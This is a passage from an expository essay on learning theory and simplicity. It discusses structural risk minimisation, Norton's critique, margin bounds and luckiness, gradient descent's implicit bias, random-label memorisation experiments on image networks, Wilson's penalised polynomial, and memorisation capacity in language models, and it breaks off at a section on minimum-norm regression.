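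The guarantee covers only rankings that do not depend on the sample. Defining a class around Learner B's rule after training, as in the earlier example, breaks the same condition. If someone had written down Learner B's table before seeing any data, its true risk of 0.41 means it would have matched all 200 examples with a probability of about 10^−46. A perfect fit is therefore strong evidence of a low true risk only if the table was chosen before the data were seen. Some rankings depend on the data in a controlled way, as with large-margin classifiers, but they need separate proofs.

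The guarantee holds for any ranking fixed in advance, so it gives no reason to prefer one ranking over another. It doesn't justify a general preference for a straight line over a quadratic that fits equally well, because a designer could have ranked the quadratic first. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David reach the same conclusion about rankings by description length: "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses."

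### Does the ranking assume a simple world?

If any ranking is allowed, a ranking's success seems to depend on whether good rules happen to come early in it. Norton (2021), in *Simplicity as a Surrogate*, argues that this is true of every successful appeal to simplicity. In Norton's view, such appeals stand in for background facts about the subject and succeed because of those facts.

Norton gives the example of a line of bird footprints on a beach. We assume that one bird made them, not two one-legged birds hopping in step, and we may call this the simpler hypothesis. But when tracks criss-cross the whole beach, we assume a flock made them, although one very busy bird would be a simpler cause. In both cases we rely on our knowledge of how birds behave.

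Norton makes the same argument about fitting curves. In one demonstration, the data come from the line y = x, with x between 0 and 0.9 and very little noise. Norton then replaces x with z, the angle whose sine is x. The true curve becomes y = sin(z), which is not a polynomial. Polynomials in z up to degree four fit the data well but go badly wrong outside the range of the data.

The example also applies to SRM. Suppose the learner has to separate points above a curve from points below it. Polynomials in z and y have the same VC dimension at each degree as polynomials in x and y, so the penalties are identical and the designer can't use capacity to choose between them. But ranking by degree puts different rules first in the two cases, and only one ranking has the correct rule at degree 1.

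In another of Norton's cases, nineteenth-century astronomers fitting an orbit to a new comet tried a parabola first, then an ellipse, then a hyperbola, rather than starting with a straight line. They took this order from physics, knowing that comets have very elongated orbits, which are hard to tell from parabolas near the sun.

Applied to SRM, the objection is that the penalty expresses a belief that the world is simple in the sense the designer chose. Any justification of the penalty would have to assume that belief, and so would be circular. Norton accepts that testing simple hypotheses first can be an efficient way to search, even if the world is not simple, but he considers this a practical convenience, not a sign that simple hypotheses are true.

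A mathematical comparison seems to support Norton. In *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022) consider two families of rules for predicting a number, a simple family and a complex one with a higher VC dimension. In a "simple world" the source follows a rule from the simple family, plus a little noise, while in a "complex world" it follows one from the complex family. They ask how many examples guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the learner picks a rule from the correct family.

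Given enough data, ERM and SRM both do so, but SRM's guarantee requires fewer examples than ERM's in a simple world and more in a complex one. For example, suppose the two families have VC dimensions of 3 and 10, their best rules differ by 0.2 in expected loss, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 5%, the formulas then require about 5,600 examples for ERM in either world. For SRM, they require about 3,100 in the simple world and 9,000 in the complex one.

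Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues conclude that a preference for simplicity can provably slow learning down. Sterkenburg thinks this may be too strong, because the comparison is between worst-case upper bounds. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues themselves note that the sample sizes are sufficient but may not be necessary. Their analysis also excludes nested families, so it does not cover polynomials ranked by degree. Picking the correct family is also a different goal from predicting well, since with few examples a rough straight line can predict better than a badly estimated rule from the correct, more complex family. Still, they are right that the value of a ranking depends on the source.

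### Small losses and large gains

Sterkenburg accepts that dependence but denies that it makes the justification circular, borrowing from the statistician Peter Grünwald, who describes a preference for simple rules as a strategy. A strategy can be "clever" or "stupid", but it can't be true or false because it is not a claim about the world. With a suitable ranking, SRM's true risk approaches the best possible for any source as the sample grows, whether or not the best rule is simple, which is one sign that SRM is clever. But this convergence can be arbitrarily slow, and the memorising Learner B also converges to the best possible risk on its 1,024 strings. Sterkenburg therefore relies on a different argument, which concerns samples of a given size.

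A designer who ranks the classes can gain a lot if the best rule is in an early class, and loses little if it isn't. Sterkenburg illustrates this with 100 nested classes, where the nth has VC dimension n and every class has weight 1/100. ERM on the largest class has an error term of √((100 + ln(1/δ))/m). SRM's error term is √((n + ln 100 + ln(1/δ))/m) if the best rule is in the nth class. Under the square root, ranking replaces 100 with n and adds ln 100, or about 4.6.

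With δ at 5%, SRM's term is lower than ERM's whenever the best rule is in one of the first 95 classes. It is 44% lower if the best rule is in the 25th class and 71% lower if it is in the first. In the worst case, where the best rule appears only in the 100th class, SRM's term is about 2% higher. These percentages are the same for every sample size.

The gain is smaller with only two classes. Sterkenburg's other illustration ranks straight lines ahead of quadratic curves for dividing a plane. The preprint gives their VC dimensions as 4 and 5, but the standard values are 3 and 6. With the preprint's values, the ranking would improve the error term by 2% if a straight line suffices and worsen it by 4% if a quadratic curve is needed, which is a poor bet. The correct values raise the possible improvement to 14% and leave the possible loss at 4%, so the correction helps Sterkenburg's argument.

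Designers usually rank the classes because the guarantee for the whole class is useless, and in that case a small loss is little comfort. Sterkenburg answers that the designer will probably find out whether the ranking suited the problem. For classes near the start of the ranking, training error is a reliable guide to true risk. If SRM returns a rule from an early class with low training error, the ranking probably suited the problem. If the training error is high, the early classes are probably no good. If SRM returns a rule from far down the ranking, the guarantee for it is weak, but its position already suggests that the ranking suited the problem badly. In either of the last two cases, the designer can choose a different ranking.

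The reply answers the charge of circularity, because the arithmetic makes no assumption about where the best rule is, but much of Norton's position is unaffected. The figures for the 100 classes are the same for any nested sequence with those VC dimensions, including one whose early classes consist of rules that look very complicated. So the argument justifies putting small classes first, but we still need background knowledge to choose which rules go into them. Sterkenburg concedes that the guarantees are stronger when the ranking matches the truth. The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni are wary of the word "simplicity" here, and describe SRM as trading fit against "something else".

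Sterkenburg also limits the argument to learners with an explicit penalty, leaving out techniques with a less settled theory, such as stopping the training of a neural network early.

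## Large-margin classifiers: simplicity measured on the sample

Structural risk minimisation requires the designer to fix a ranking of rules before seeing the data. Large-margin methods use a ranking based on each rule's margin on the training sample, which can't be computed in advance, so they need a different guarantee.

Suppose a spam filter represents each email as a vector x of d = 10,000 numbers, each recording how often a particular word appears. A linear rule has one weight per word, collected in a vector w, and labels the email +1 (spam) if the weighted sum w·x is positive and −1 otherwise. The boundary between the labels, where w·x = 0, is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. A general hyperplane also has an adjustable threshold, which the designer can reproduce by adding a constant input.

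Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no labels, so we can give w length 1. The absolute value of w·x is then the distance from x to the hyperplane. If a rule labels every training example correctly, its margin γ is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training example. Because distances depend on the scale of the data, the theory also uses a radius R, an upper bound on the lengths of the inputs. The support vector machine, which Corinna Cortes and Vapnik introduced in 1995, returns the hyperplane with the largest margin.

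### 100 instead of 10,001

Hyperplanes in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, which is 10,001 for the spam filter. With 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, the VC error term is about 1.0 before multiplying by the constant, so the bound is vacuous.

Suppose we count only the labellings that hyperplanes through the origin can produce with a margin of at least γ. If all the points lie within distance R of the origin, the largest set these hyperplanes can label in every possible way has at most R²/γ² points. With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 100 points, whatever the number of dimensions.

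To prove this, suppose such hyperplanes can produce every labelling of k points. For each labelling, some w of length 1 satisfies y(w·x) ≥ γ at every point, where y is the point's label. Adding up these k inequalities shows that the sum of the vectors yx has length at least kγ. If we choose the labels by tossing coins, the squared length of that sum is at most kR² on average, because the cross terms cancel. Some labelling therefore gives a length of at most R√k, so kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ R²/γ².

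The same calculation shows why a large margin is unlikely to arise by chance. In 10,000 dimensions, hyperplanes can match any labelling of 1,000 typical points. But a margin of 0.1 requires the sum's squared length to be at least 10,000, and the average squared length over random labellings is at most 1,000. At most one labelling in ten can therefore have such a margin.

### A ranking that depends on the sample

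A hyperplane's margin depends on the sample. The same hyperplane may be 0.2 away from the nearest email in one sample and 0.001 away in another. Structural risk minimisation requires the designer to fix the classes before seeing the sample, so the designer cannot define the first class as the hyperplanes of margin at least 0.1, the next as those of margin at least 0.05, and so on.

By 1982, Vapnik had proposed using these distances. Bartlett reports in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than…* that Vapnik's results bounded the errors on a set of test examples in terms of the rule's outputs on both the training and the test data, but a designer who wants a guarantee for future emails has only the training data.

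Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998), in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, showed how to let the sample determine the ranking of rules. Before seeing the data, the designer fixes a luckiness function, such as the margin, which assigns a number to every pair of a sample and a rule. Once the data arrive, this function ranks the rules. The guarantee is tight if the sample turns out to be lucky, and loose but still valid otherwise.

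The proof uses a second sample of m examples from the same source. A rule that fits the first sample but has a true risk above ε will probably make at least εm/2 mistakes on the second. Since all 2m examples are independent, we can draw them in pairs and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair goes into which sample. If a rule makes k mistakes on the 2m examples, the chance that they all fall in the second sample is at most 2^−k. Multiplying this by the number of ways the candidate rules can label the 2m examples bounds the chance that any bad rule fits the first sample.

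The theorem requires that, with high probability, a rule's luckiness on the first m examples limits how many different labellings the equally lucky rules produce on all 2m. Without this condition, a designer could call a rule lucky merely because it fits the data.

The proof for margins needs one more step, because a hyperplane that is far from every point in the first sample may pass close to points in the second. Bartlett's proof replaces each hyperplane with a function from a finite list, chosen so that its outputs on all 2m points differ from the hyperplane's by less than γ/2. The replacement still labels every point in the first sample correctly, by more than γ/2. Wherever the hyperplane makes a mistake on the second sample, the replacement is either wrong or correct by less than γ/2. The proof therefore only has to count the replacements.

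*Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) describes a later proof that shows why a short list is enough. The proof uses a random projection to turn the d weights into k numbers, then rounds those numbers to a grid. If k is about 1/γ² times a logarithmic factor, the outputs change by less than γ/2 on nearly all inputs. The number of grid points grows exponentially with k but does not depend on d. A large margin therefore allows a short description of a rule that approximates the hyperplane, even if an exact description of all 10,000 weights would be long.

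### How good the guarantees are

For R = 1, the bound that Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor proved in 1999 limits the true risk of a hyperplane that fits m examples with margin γ to a constant times

ln²(m)/(γ²m) + ln(e/δ)/m.

With γ = 0.1, m = 10,000 and δ = 5%, this expression is about 0.85. A 2020 proof by Allan Grønlund and colleagues replaced ln²(m) with ln(m), which reduces the value to 0.09. Larsen and Schalburg replaced ln(m) with ln(eγ²m), which gives 0.06. All three figures omit unknown constant factors, and the early constants were large. *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (2002) reports reducing the constants to 9 or 18, from 1,000 in one earlier bound and an unstated value in another.

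Larsen and Schalburg's bound also covers noisy data, with an added term for the training examples that a rule gets wrong or that lie within γ of its boundary. If these make up 5% of the 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.05 plus about 0.10 times the constant.

Like uniform convergence bounds, these bounds cover every hyperplane at once, but their error term depends on the margin. Two hyperplanes that both fit the 10,000 emails perfectly can therefore get different guarantees. If one has a margin of 0.1 and the other has a margin of 0.001, the second gets no useful guarantee, because the bound is vacuous for margins below 1/√m, which is 0.01 here. Two hyperplanes with the same margin get the same guarantee, even if one is much worse on new emails.

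No bound that uses only the margin and the sample size can be much better than Larsen and Schalburg's. Grønlund and colleagues proved that, for a wide range of margins, there is a source on which some hyperplane reaches the given margin but has a true risk of the same order as that bound.

A rule with a short formula can still have a small margin. Suppose the inputs are strings of 10,000 random bits, coded as +0.01 and −0.01 so that every input vector has length 1, and the source labels each string by its first bit. The rule "first bit" takes one symbol, and the counting bound for one-symbol formulas needs only about 245 examples for ε = δ = 0.05. As a hyperplane, this rule has a margin of 0.01, so R²/γ² is 10,000. With 1,000 examples, even the largest-margin hyperplane typically has a margin of no more than about 0.033, which is too small for a useful bound. Margin bounds are better suited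 to rules that combine many weak clues pointing the same way than to rules that depend on a single coordinate.

### The size of a network's weights

An SVM can be trained by fixing the length of w at 1 and maximising the margin, or equivalently by requiring y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every example and minimising the length of w. The largest margin is 1 divided by that minimum length, so a large margin means small weights.

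Bartlett extended this idea to neural networks in a result published in full in 1998. The networks consist of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed S-shaped function, and the sizes of the weights entering each unit add up to at most A. An example counts as distinctly correct if the network's output has the right sign and is at least γ from zero.

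With high probability, the true risk is at most the share of training examples that are not distinctly correct, plus a term that grows no faster (ignoring logarithmic factors) than

(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √(log n / m),

where ℓ is the number of layers, n is the number of inputs and c is a constant. For a fixed γ, the term does not depend on the number of units or weights. A class of two-layer networks with any number of units can have infinite VC dimension and still get this guarantee.

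Bartlett used the fat-shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, with each output at least γ above or below a level fixed for that input. Small weights keep this dimension low because they allow a weighted sum of many units to be approximated by an average of relatively few. For example, if the absolute values of the output weights add up to 5 and each unit's output is between −1 and 1, a suitably scaled average of 2,500 units is typically within 0.1 of the full sum, even if the network has millions of units.

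The guarantee weakens quickly as the weights or the number of layers grow. Doubling A multiplies the error term by 8 for two layers and by 32,768 for five. Bartlett therefore offers the result as a plausible explanation of why networks predict well, provided that in practice they fit the data with small weights. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, later proved a margin bound that depends instead on the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch its input. The bound multiplies these factors, so ten layers that can each double the length of an input contribute a factor of 1,024.

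A designer can limit the weights in advance and rank networks by that limit, as in ordinary structural risk minimisation. But the designer needs the sample to tell whether a network with small weights classifies the examples correctly by a large margin. Bartlett's first theorem requires the designer to choose the margin γ beforehand, which Bartlett says "seems unnatural" because a suitable value depends on the examples. The full version of the theorem holds for all values of γ at once.

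### Counting what the algorithm would have returned

These bounds apply to any rule with a given margin, however the learner found it. In *From Margin To Sparsity* (2000), Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson instead studied a particular learner, the perceptron. It goes through the examples repeatedly and adds yx to its weights whenever it misclassifies an example x with label y. If some hyperplane through the origin separates the data with margin γ, the perceptron makes at most R²/γ² corrections before it fits the whole sample.

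With γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 corrections. Running it again on only the examples that caused them would give the same rule, so the remaining 9,900 or more emails serve as a test of a rule that did not depend on them. A counting argument that allows for all the ways of choosing up to 100 examples out of 10,000 then limits the true risk to about 5.8% at δ = 5%, with no unknown constant.

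The perceptron doesn't maximize the margin, and the rule it returns may have a tiny one. Its guarantee depends instead on the margin an SVM would achieve on the same data. Simplicity here is therefore a property of the sample, which some rule separates with a large margin, even if the perceptron returns a different rule. Graepel and colleagues note the irony that their guarantee for the perceptron was better than those then available for the SVM.

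In *Algorithmic Luckiness*, Herbrich and Williamson build a general theory from this kind of analysis. They again imagine 2m examples, but count only the rules that the algorithm would return if it trained on any half of them. The designer fixes a luckiness function that scores the algorithm's result on a sample, and in the proof they ignore halves that would give a less lucky result than the actual training sample. If few different rules remain, the guarantee is tight, even if the algorithm could have returned a huge number of different rules on other data.

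Learners A and B from the 10-bit string example show the difference this makes. Suppose m is 200 and the source labels each string by its first bit. If the designer scores Learner A by how short its returned formula is, and that formula has one symbol, the designer has to count at most twelve rules.

Learner B returns a different table for nearly every selection of strings labelled 1. Across the possible halves of 400 examples, it returns roughly 10^50 tables. Each table typically makes about 82 mistakes on the other half, and the chance that a random split puts all of them in that half is at most 2^−82, or about 2 × 10^−25. Multiplying this by 10^50 gives a bound of about 2 × 10^25, which provides no guarantee because it is greater than 1.

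Herbrich and Williamson also applied their theory to the learner that maximises the margin. The resulting bound depends on the margin, the number of examples that determine the weights and how closely the training data cluster. Such a measure gives more information about the returned rule than the VC dimension does, but to use it, the designer must know what the algorithm would have done with other samples.

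### Gradient descent finds the largest margin

An SVM is designed to maximise the margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss also does this on separable data, even though maximising the margin is not its explicit goal. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−y(w·x))), which is close to zero when the example is far on the correct side of the boundary.

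If a hyperplane separates the data, longer weights always reduce this loss further, so it never reaches zero and the weights grow without limit. The labels, however, depend only on the weights' direction. Suppose one example is at distance 1 from the boundary, another at distance 2, and w has length 10. If the two inputs have the same length, the nearer example contributes about e^10, or 22,000, times as much to the gradient. As w grows, only the nearest examples matter, and they gradually turn the hyperplane towards the position with the largest margin.

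In the theorem, after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector with y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every example, and so points in the direction of the largest-margin hyperplane. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and never grows faster than log log t. The direction of w(t) therefore converges to that of ŵ.

The theorem assumes that a hyperplane through the origin separates the data, that the step size is constant and small enough, and that the loss is smooth and falls towards zero exponentially, as the logistic loss does. It holds for any starting weights, whereas in regression with squared loss the solution that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts.

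Convergence is very slow. For almost all datasets, the distance from the limiting direction after t steps shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from 1,000 steps to a million divides the loss by about 1,000 but only halves the distance. A designer who stops training when the loss is tiny may therefore get a rule with a margin well below the maximum. The margin bounds still apply to that rule, using the margin it reached.

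Soudry and colleagues also trained a network to classify images, although the theorem does not strictly apply to it. Between passes 400 and 4,000 through the data, its training error fell from 0.07% to 0 and its error on validation images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, but its loss on the validation images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory predicts such a rise for linear rules, because growing weights increase the loss on every image that the rule still gets wrong.

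By 2018, the same group and others had extended the result to problems with more than two labels and to stochastic gradient descent, which uses only some of the examples at each step. The result also holds for a deep network if training adjusts a single layer, the loss goes to zero and the units eventually stop switching on and off. Adding a threshold in the usual way changes the limit slightly, because gradient descent then keeps both the threshold and the weights small, while the standard SVM keeps only the weights small.

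The result fails for losses that decrease too slowly, such as those with polynomial tails. It also fails for some popular variants of gradient descent that adapt the step size for each weight, such as Adam and AdaGrad. In one experiment, Adam had not reached the largest-margin direction after two million passes through the data. For AdaGrad, the limit can depend on the starting weights and the step size. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises a different margin, based on the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of ordinary length.

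### What the designer still chooses

The largest-margin rule also depends on the units in which the designer measures the inputs. Suppose the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) have label +1, and the points (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5) have label −1. The largest-margin rule through the origin outputs +1 when x₁ + x₂ is positive. If the designer changes the units of the second coordinate so that its values are multiplied by 20, the new largest-margin rule, written in the original units, outputs +1 when 1.5x₁ + 200x₂ is positive. The two rules agree on all four examples but disagree on the point (2, −0.5). The data do not determine which units are right, just as they did not determine whether to write polynomials in x or in Norton's z.

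With an SVM, the designer chooses the inputs and their units, the limit R, the measure of distance and the preference for large margins before seeing any data. The sample then determines which hyperplanes have large margins and how large the best margin is, and training selects the rule. With gradient descent on the logistic loss, the choice of algorithm and loss sets the preference in advance, and the designer may not realize it. In both cases, the value γ = 0.1 that reduces 10,001 to 100 comes from the sample.

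## Image classifiers that can also memorise random labels

Large image-recognition networks might predict well because training reaches only a small, simple part of their hypothesis class. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this idea by replacing the label of every training image with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". This left no pattern linking images to labels. They then trained the same networks in the same way.

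Most of the experiments used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. After cropping, each image consists of 2,352 numbers. The table shows four networks: small versions of two well-known designs, Inception and Alexnet, and two plain networks, one with three layers of 512 units between input and output and the other with one such layer. The networks have between 24 and 35 parameters per training image.

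Explicit regularisers are additions to training that discourage complicated rules. Here they were weight decay, which penalises large weights, and random cropping, which varies the part of each picture that the network receives. Only Inception and Alexnet were trained with random cropping, and the random-label runs used neither regulariser. All accuracies are percentages.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels, regularisers on | Test accuracy, true labels, regularisers off | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
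|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.1 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Alexnet | 1,387,786 | 81.2 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Plain, three layers | 1,735,178 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| Plain, one layer | 1,209,866 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

With true labels and no regularisers, all four networks fit the training set perfectly. They fit random labels almost as well, but their test accuracy was then no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer.

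Networks also reached zero training error when random noise replaced the pixels, and they began to fit the data sooner than with real images and random labels. This may be because noise images differ from one another more than two photographs of cats do. When only some of the labels were random, the network fitted those too, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels. Trained on true labels, it reached a test accuracy of 77.8% with every regulariser on and 59.8% with none, while guessing would give 0.1%. Regularisers therefore help, but the networks predict far better than chance without them. Regularisers also don't reliably prevent memorisation, since the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of random labels with two of them on. Alexnet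 was an exception, because it failed to fit random labels with weight decay, but weight decay alone raised its test accuracy on true labels by only 1.3 points.

### The VC dimension of one of the networks

The plain one-layer network is simple enough that its VC dimension can be bounded. Its units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers is at most a constant times WL log W. For a two-class version of the tested network, with 1,205,249 parameters and two layers of weights, the exact form of their bound gives a VC dimension of at most about 38 million.

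Showing that the VC dimension is large requires a lower bound. Bartlett and colleagues also proved one, but only for specially designed networks, so we derive one for this network. We place points in 2,352 dimensions so that no hyperplane contains more than 2,352 of them, and label them in any way. We then divide the points with the rarer label into groups of at most 2,352 and pass a hyperplane through each group that misses all the other points. Three ReLUs can produce a narrow ridge that is positive on a hyperplane and zero beyond a tiny distance from it. With one ridge for each hyperplane, their sum is positive at exactly the points with the rarer label. The 512 units are enough for 170 ridges, so the network can fit any labelling of 2 × 170 × 2,352 points, and its VC dimension is at least about 800,000.

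The VC dimension is therefore between about 800,000 and 38 million. With 50,000 images, even the lower figure gives an error term of 4.0 before it is multiplied by the constant. A smaller constant would not help, for the same reason as with Learners A and B. If a source draws uniformly from 800,000 points that the class can label in every possible way, some rule in the class fits all 50,000 examples and is wrong at least 93% of the time.

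Real photographs may be easier than this worst case. Rademacher complexity accounts for this because it is calculated on the actual inputs. Each input is given a random label of +1 or −1, and the calculation finds the highest correlation with those labels that any rule in the class achieves. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this correlation over the random labellings. If the class can fit every labelling of the inputs, the value is 1 and the resulting guarantee is vacuous. Zhang and colleagues infer from their results that the value for many networks is close to 1 on real images.

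They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs with d coordinates. The proof projects the inputs onto a line so that each lands at a different position, and places one ReLU's threshold just before each position. Working from left to right, it then sets each unit's output weight to give the next input its required value. For CIFAR10 this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any of the four networks, but the layer is much wider.

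### The rules that training can reach

In a 2021 update, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, the same team informally defined effective capacity as the size of the set of rules that training can reach. If this set is small, that could explain the good test results even if the whole class is huge, as with the effective hypothesis space of an Occam algorithm.

When labels are random, every rule has a true risk of 90%, because nothing about an image predicts its label. Inception's training error was 0, so the gap between training error and true risk was 90 percentage points. A guarantee that depends only on the reachable rules, the sample size and δ must hold for every source, including one with random labels. It therefore can't limit the gap to less than 90 points for true labels either, although the actual gap there was only about 14 points without regularisers.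 Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that if the reachable set were simple, the training error on random labels would have been high, like the true risk.

The update uses the experiment as a test of any proposed explanation. A measure that has the same value for true and random labels can't explain why the network predicts well only when trained on the true ones. The capacity of the class and the capacity of the reachable set both fail this test. Uniform stability, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the learner's loss, also fails, because it is a property of the algorithm and doesn't depend on the labels.

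A measure such as the length of Learner A's formula could pass the test. The formula is one symbol long when the source labels strings by their first bit, but usually very long when the labels are coin tosses. Margins could also pass, since a network might fit random labels only with a smaller margin relative to its weights. The test also doesn't rule out bounds that cover only the rules training returns on typical data.

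### What the experiment leaves open

The fundamental theorem still holds, because it concerns guarantees that cover every source. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a learner can do well on particular sources without such a guarantee. The experiment refutes only the explanation that these networks predict well because their class, or the part of it that training reaches, is simple.

The random-label experiment doesn't show what selects the good rule. Ease of training can't be the reason, since random labels were easy to fit too. The network's design clearly matters. Without regularisers, Inception's test accuracy was 33 points higher than that of the plain three-layer network, which has slightly more parameters and fits random labels equally well. The designer chooses the architecture before seeing any data, so part of what makes the selected rule good is fixed ex ante. But here the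 architecture acts as a preference among rules, because the network can still fit the wrong labels.

A network trained on random labels memorises them, but it also learns about the structure of the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that the network's weights align with the main directions in which the images vary, and that this alignment can speed up or slow down later training on other labels.

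Earlier experiments had suggested that a network's size does not determine how well it predicts. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing size and no explicit regulariser. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 32 units were enough for zero training error, but adding more units kept lowering the test error.

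Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether larger networks generalise better only because they can represent a better rule. They trained a network with four hidden units and replaced every label in the data with that network's output, so four units were enough to represent the labelling rule exactly. Test error still fell as networks grew beyond the size needed to fit the training data perfectly, even when 5% of the labels were random.

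Neyshabur and colleagues noted that most of the perfect fits available to a large network would predict very badly. They suggested that training favours fits of low complexity, perhaps those with small weights, and described this as a hidden form of capacity control. The later random-label results contradict this idea if it means a fixed limit on what training can reach. Both experiments are compatible with a preference for small weights that still allows large ones when fitting the data requires them.

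### Wilson's polynomial

Wilson argues that such a preference is all we need, and that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. The main example is a polynomial of degree 150, with coefficients w₀ to w₁₅₀, trained to minimise

error on the data + Σ γ^j w_j², where γ > 1.

The penalty on a coefficient grows with the power of x it multiplies. The polynomial can still pass through any values at up to 151 different points, and Wilson weights the error term so heavily that training fits the data almost exactly. The resulting curve follows simple or complex structure in the data reasonably well, and it also passes through every point when the data are pure noise.

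For example, suppose γ is 2 and the data are the points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The polynomials x, x³ and x¹⁴⁹ all fit perfectly, but their penalties are 2, 8 and about 7 × 10⁴⁴. A mixture of powers, 0.75x + 0.19x³ + 0.05x⁵ and so on, has a penalty of only 1.5 and stays within about 0.11 of the line y = x between −1 and 1. Wilson's statement that the preferred fit to data on a straight line is the line itself is therefore only approximately right.

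Wilson also compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with unpenalised ones of degrees 2 and 15, on three problems of varying complexity. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others at every sample size, averaged over 100 fits.

To show that networks are not special, Wilson cites a repeat of the partly random CIFAR10 experiment with a Gaussian process, a method that starts from a probability distribution over functions. It fitted all the altered labels, and like the networks, it predicted steadily worse as the share of altered labels rose. The probability it assigned to the training labels before fitting them also fell, so that probability passes the randomisation test. Wilson argues that bounds based on a trained network's compressed size pass it too.

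The 2016 paper concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which such enormous networks are simple. Wilson offers compressed size as that measure. The 2021 update leaves this statement out of its conclusion but still holds that the results are hard to explain with traditional measures. Wilson agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail here, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the older alternatives were already enough.

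The polynomial shows, without any neural network, that a class able to fit pure noise can also predict well. It is less useful for explaining why networks do so, because Wilson wrote the preference for low powers into the objective in advance, much as a designer ranks classes for structural risk minimisation. The networks trained without regularisers had no such penalty. Wilson concedes that their implicit preference differs from the polynomial's, and that researchers are only beginning to understand what influences it.

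But a preference for low powers can arise without an explicit penalty. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe fitting a curve with Legendre polynomials, a family with one polynomial for each degree. On the usual scale, higher-degree polynomials take smaller values on average, so they need larger coefficients to contribute as much. The coefficient at degree 10 must be about 4.6 times as large as the coefficient of the constant. Gradient descent starting from zero favours small coefficients, so it fits what it can with low degrees and uses high ones mainly for what remains. The designer controls the strength of this preference by choosing the scale, perhaps without thinking of it as a preference.

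### Memorisation in newer networks

Large language models usually can't memorise their whole training set. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random strings, which can only be memorised. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. One recent model of that size was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about 500 tokens for each bit it could store. By contrast, the random CIFAR10 labels contain only about 166,000 bits, or 0.14 bits for each parameter of the smallest network in the table.

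Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. Models trained on still more data memorised individual passages less and predicted new text better. One theory Morris and colleagues offer is that a model without room to store examples separately has to use patterns the examples share. If so, part of the simplicity of what the model learns comes from an ex ante limit on its capacity, somewhat like the cap on description length in an Occam algorithm.

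But some networks generalise even when they have room to memorise. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to divide whole numbers modulo a prime. They used half of all possible problems for training, or 6,328 for the prime 113. They estimated that these networks can store 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorising that many random answers would take about 55,000 parameters. Networks with estimated capacities well above this requirement still learned to solve unseen problems with no delay. Only even larger networks consistently fit the training problems first and solved the unseen ones later, a pattern known as grokking.

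Song and Ye attribute the difference to speed. They timed how long each network took to learn division and how long it took to memorise an equal quantity of random answers. Their fitted formula gives about 3,100 passes through the data for memorisation if the answers fill half the network's capacity, but only 37 if they fill a tenth. The network size at which memorisation becomes faster than learning division correlates with the size at which grokking begins, although the two don't match exactly.

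The network's capacity to represent both rules therefore doesn't fully determine which one training finds first. Speed can't fully explain the outcome either, because a network that groks first learns a rule that fits the training problems, then with further training learns one that also solves unseen problems. Something other than training accuracy must favour the second rule.

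## Minimum-norm regression: how gradient descent chooses among perfect fits

For linear regression, unlike for most networks, we can say exactly which of many perfect fits training will produce. The labels are now numbers, a rule predicts with a weighted sum w·x of the inputs, and training error and true risk are average squared differences between prediction and label. With more weights than examples, infinitely many rules usually fit the sample exactly. The one gradient descent returns depends only on its starting weights.

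### One equation with two weights

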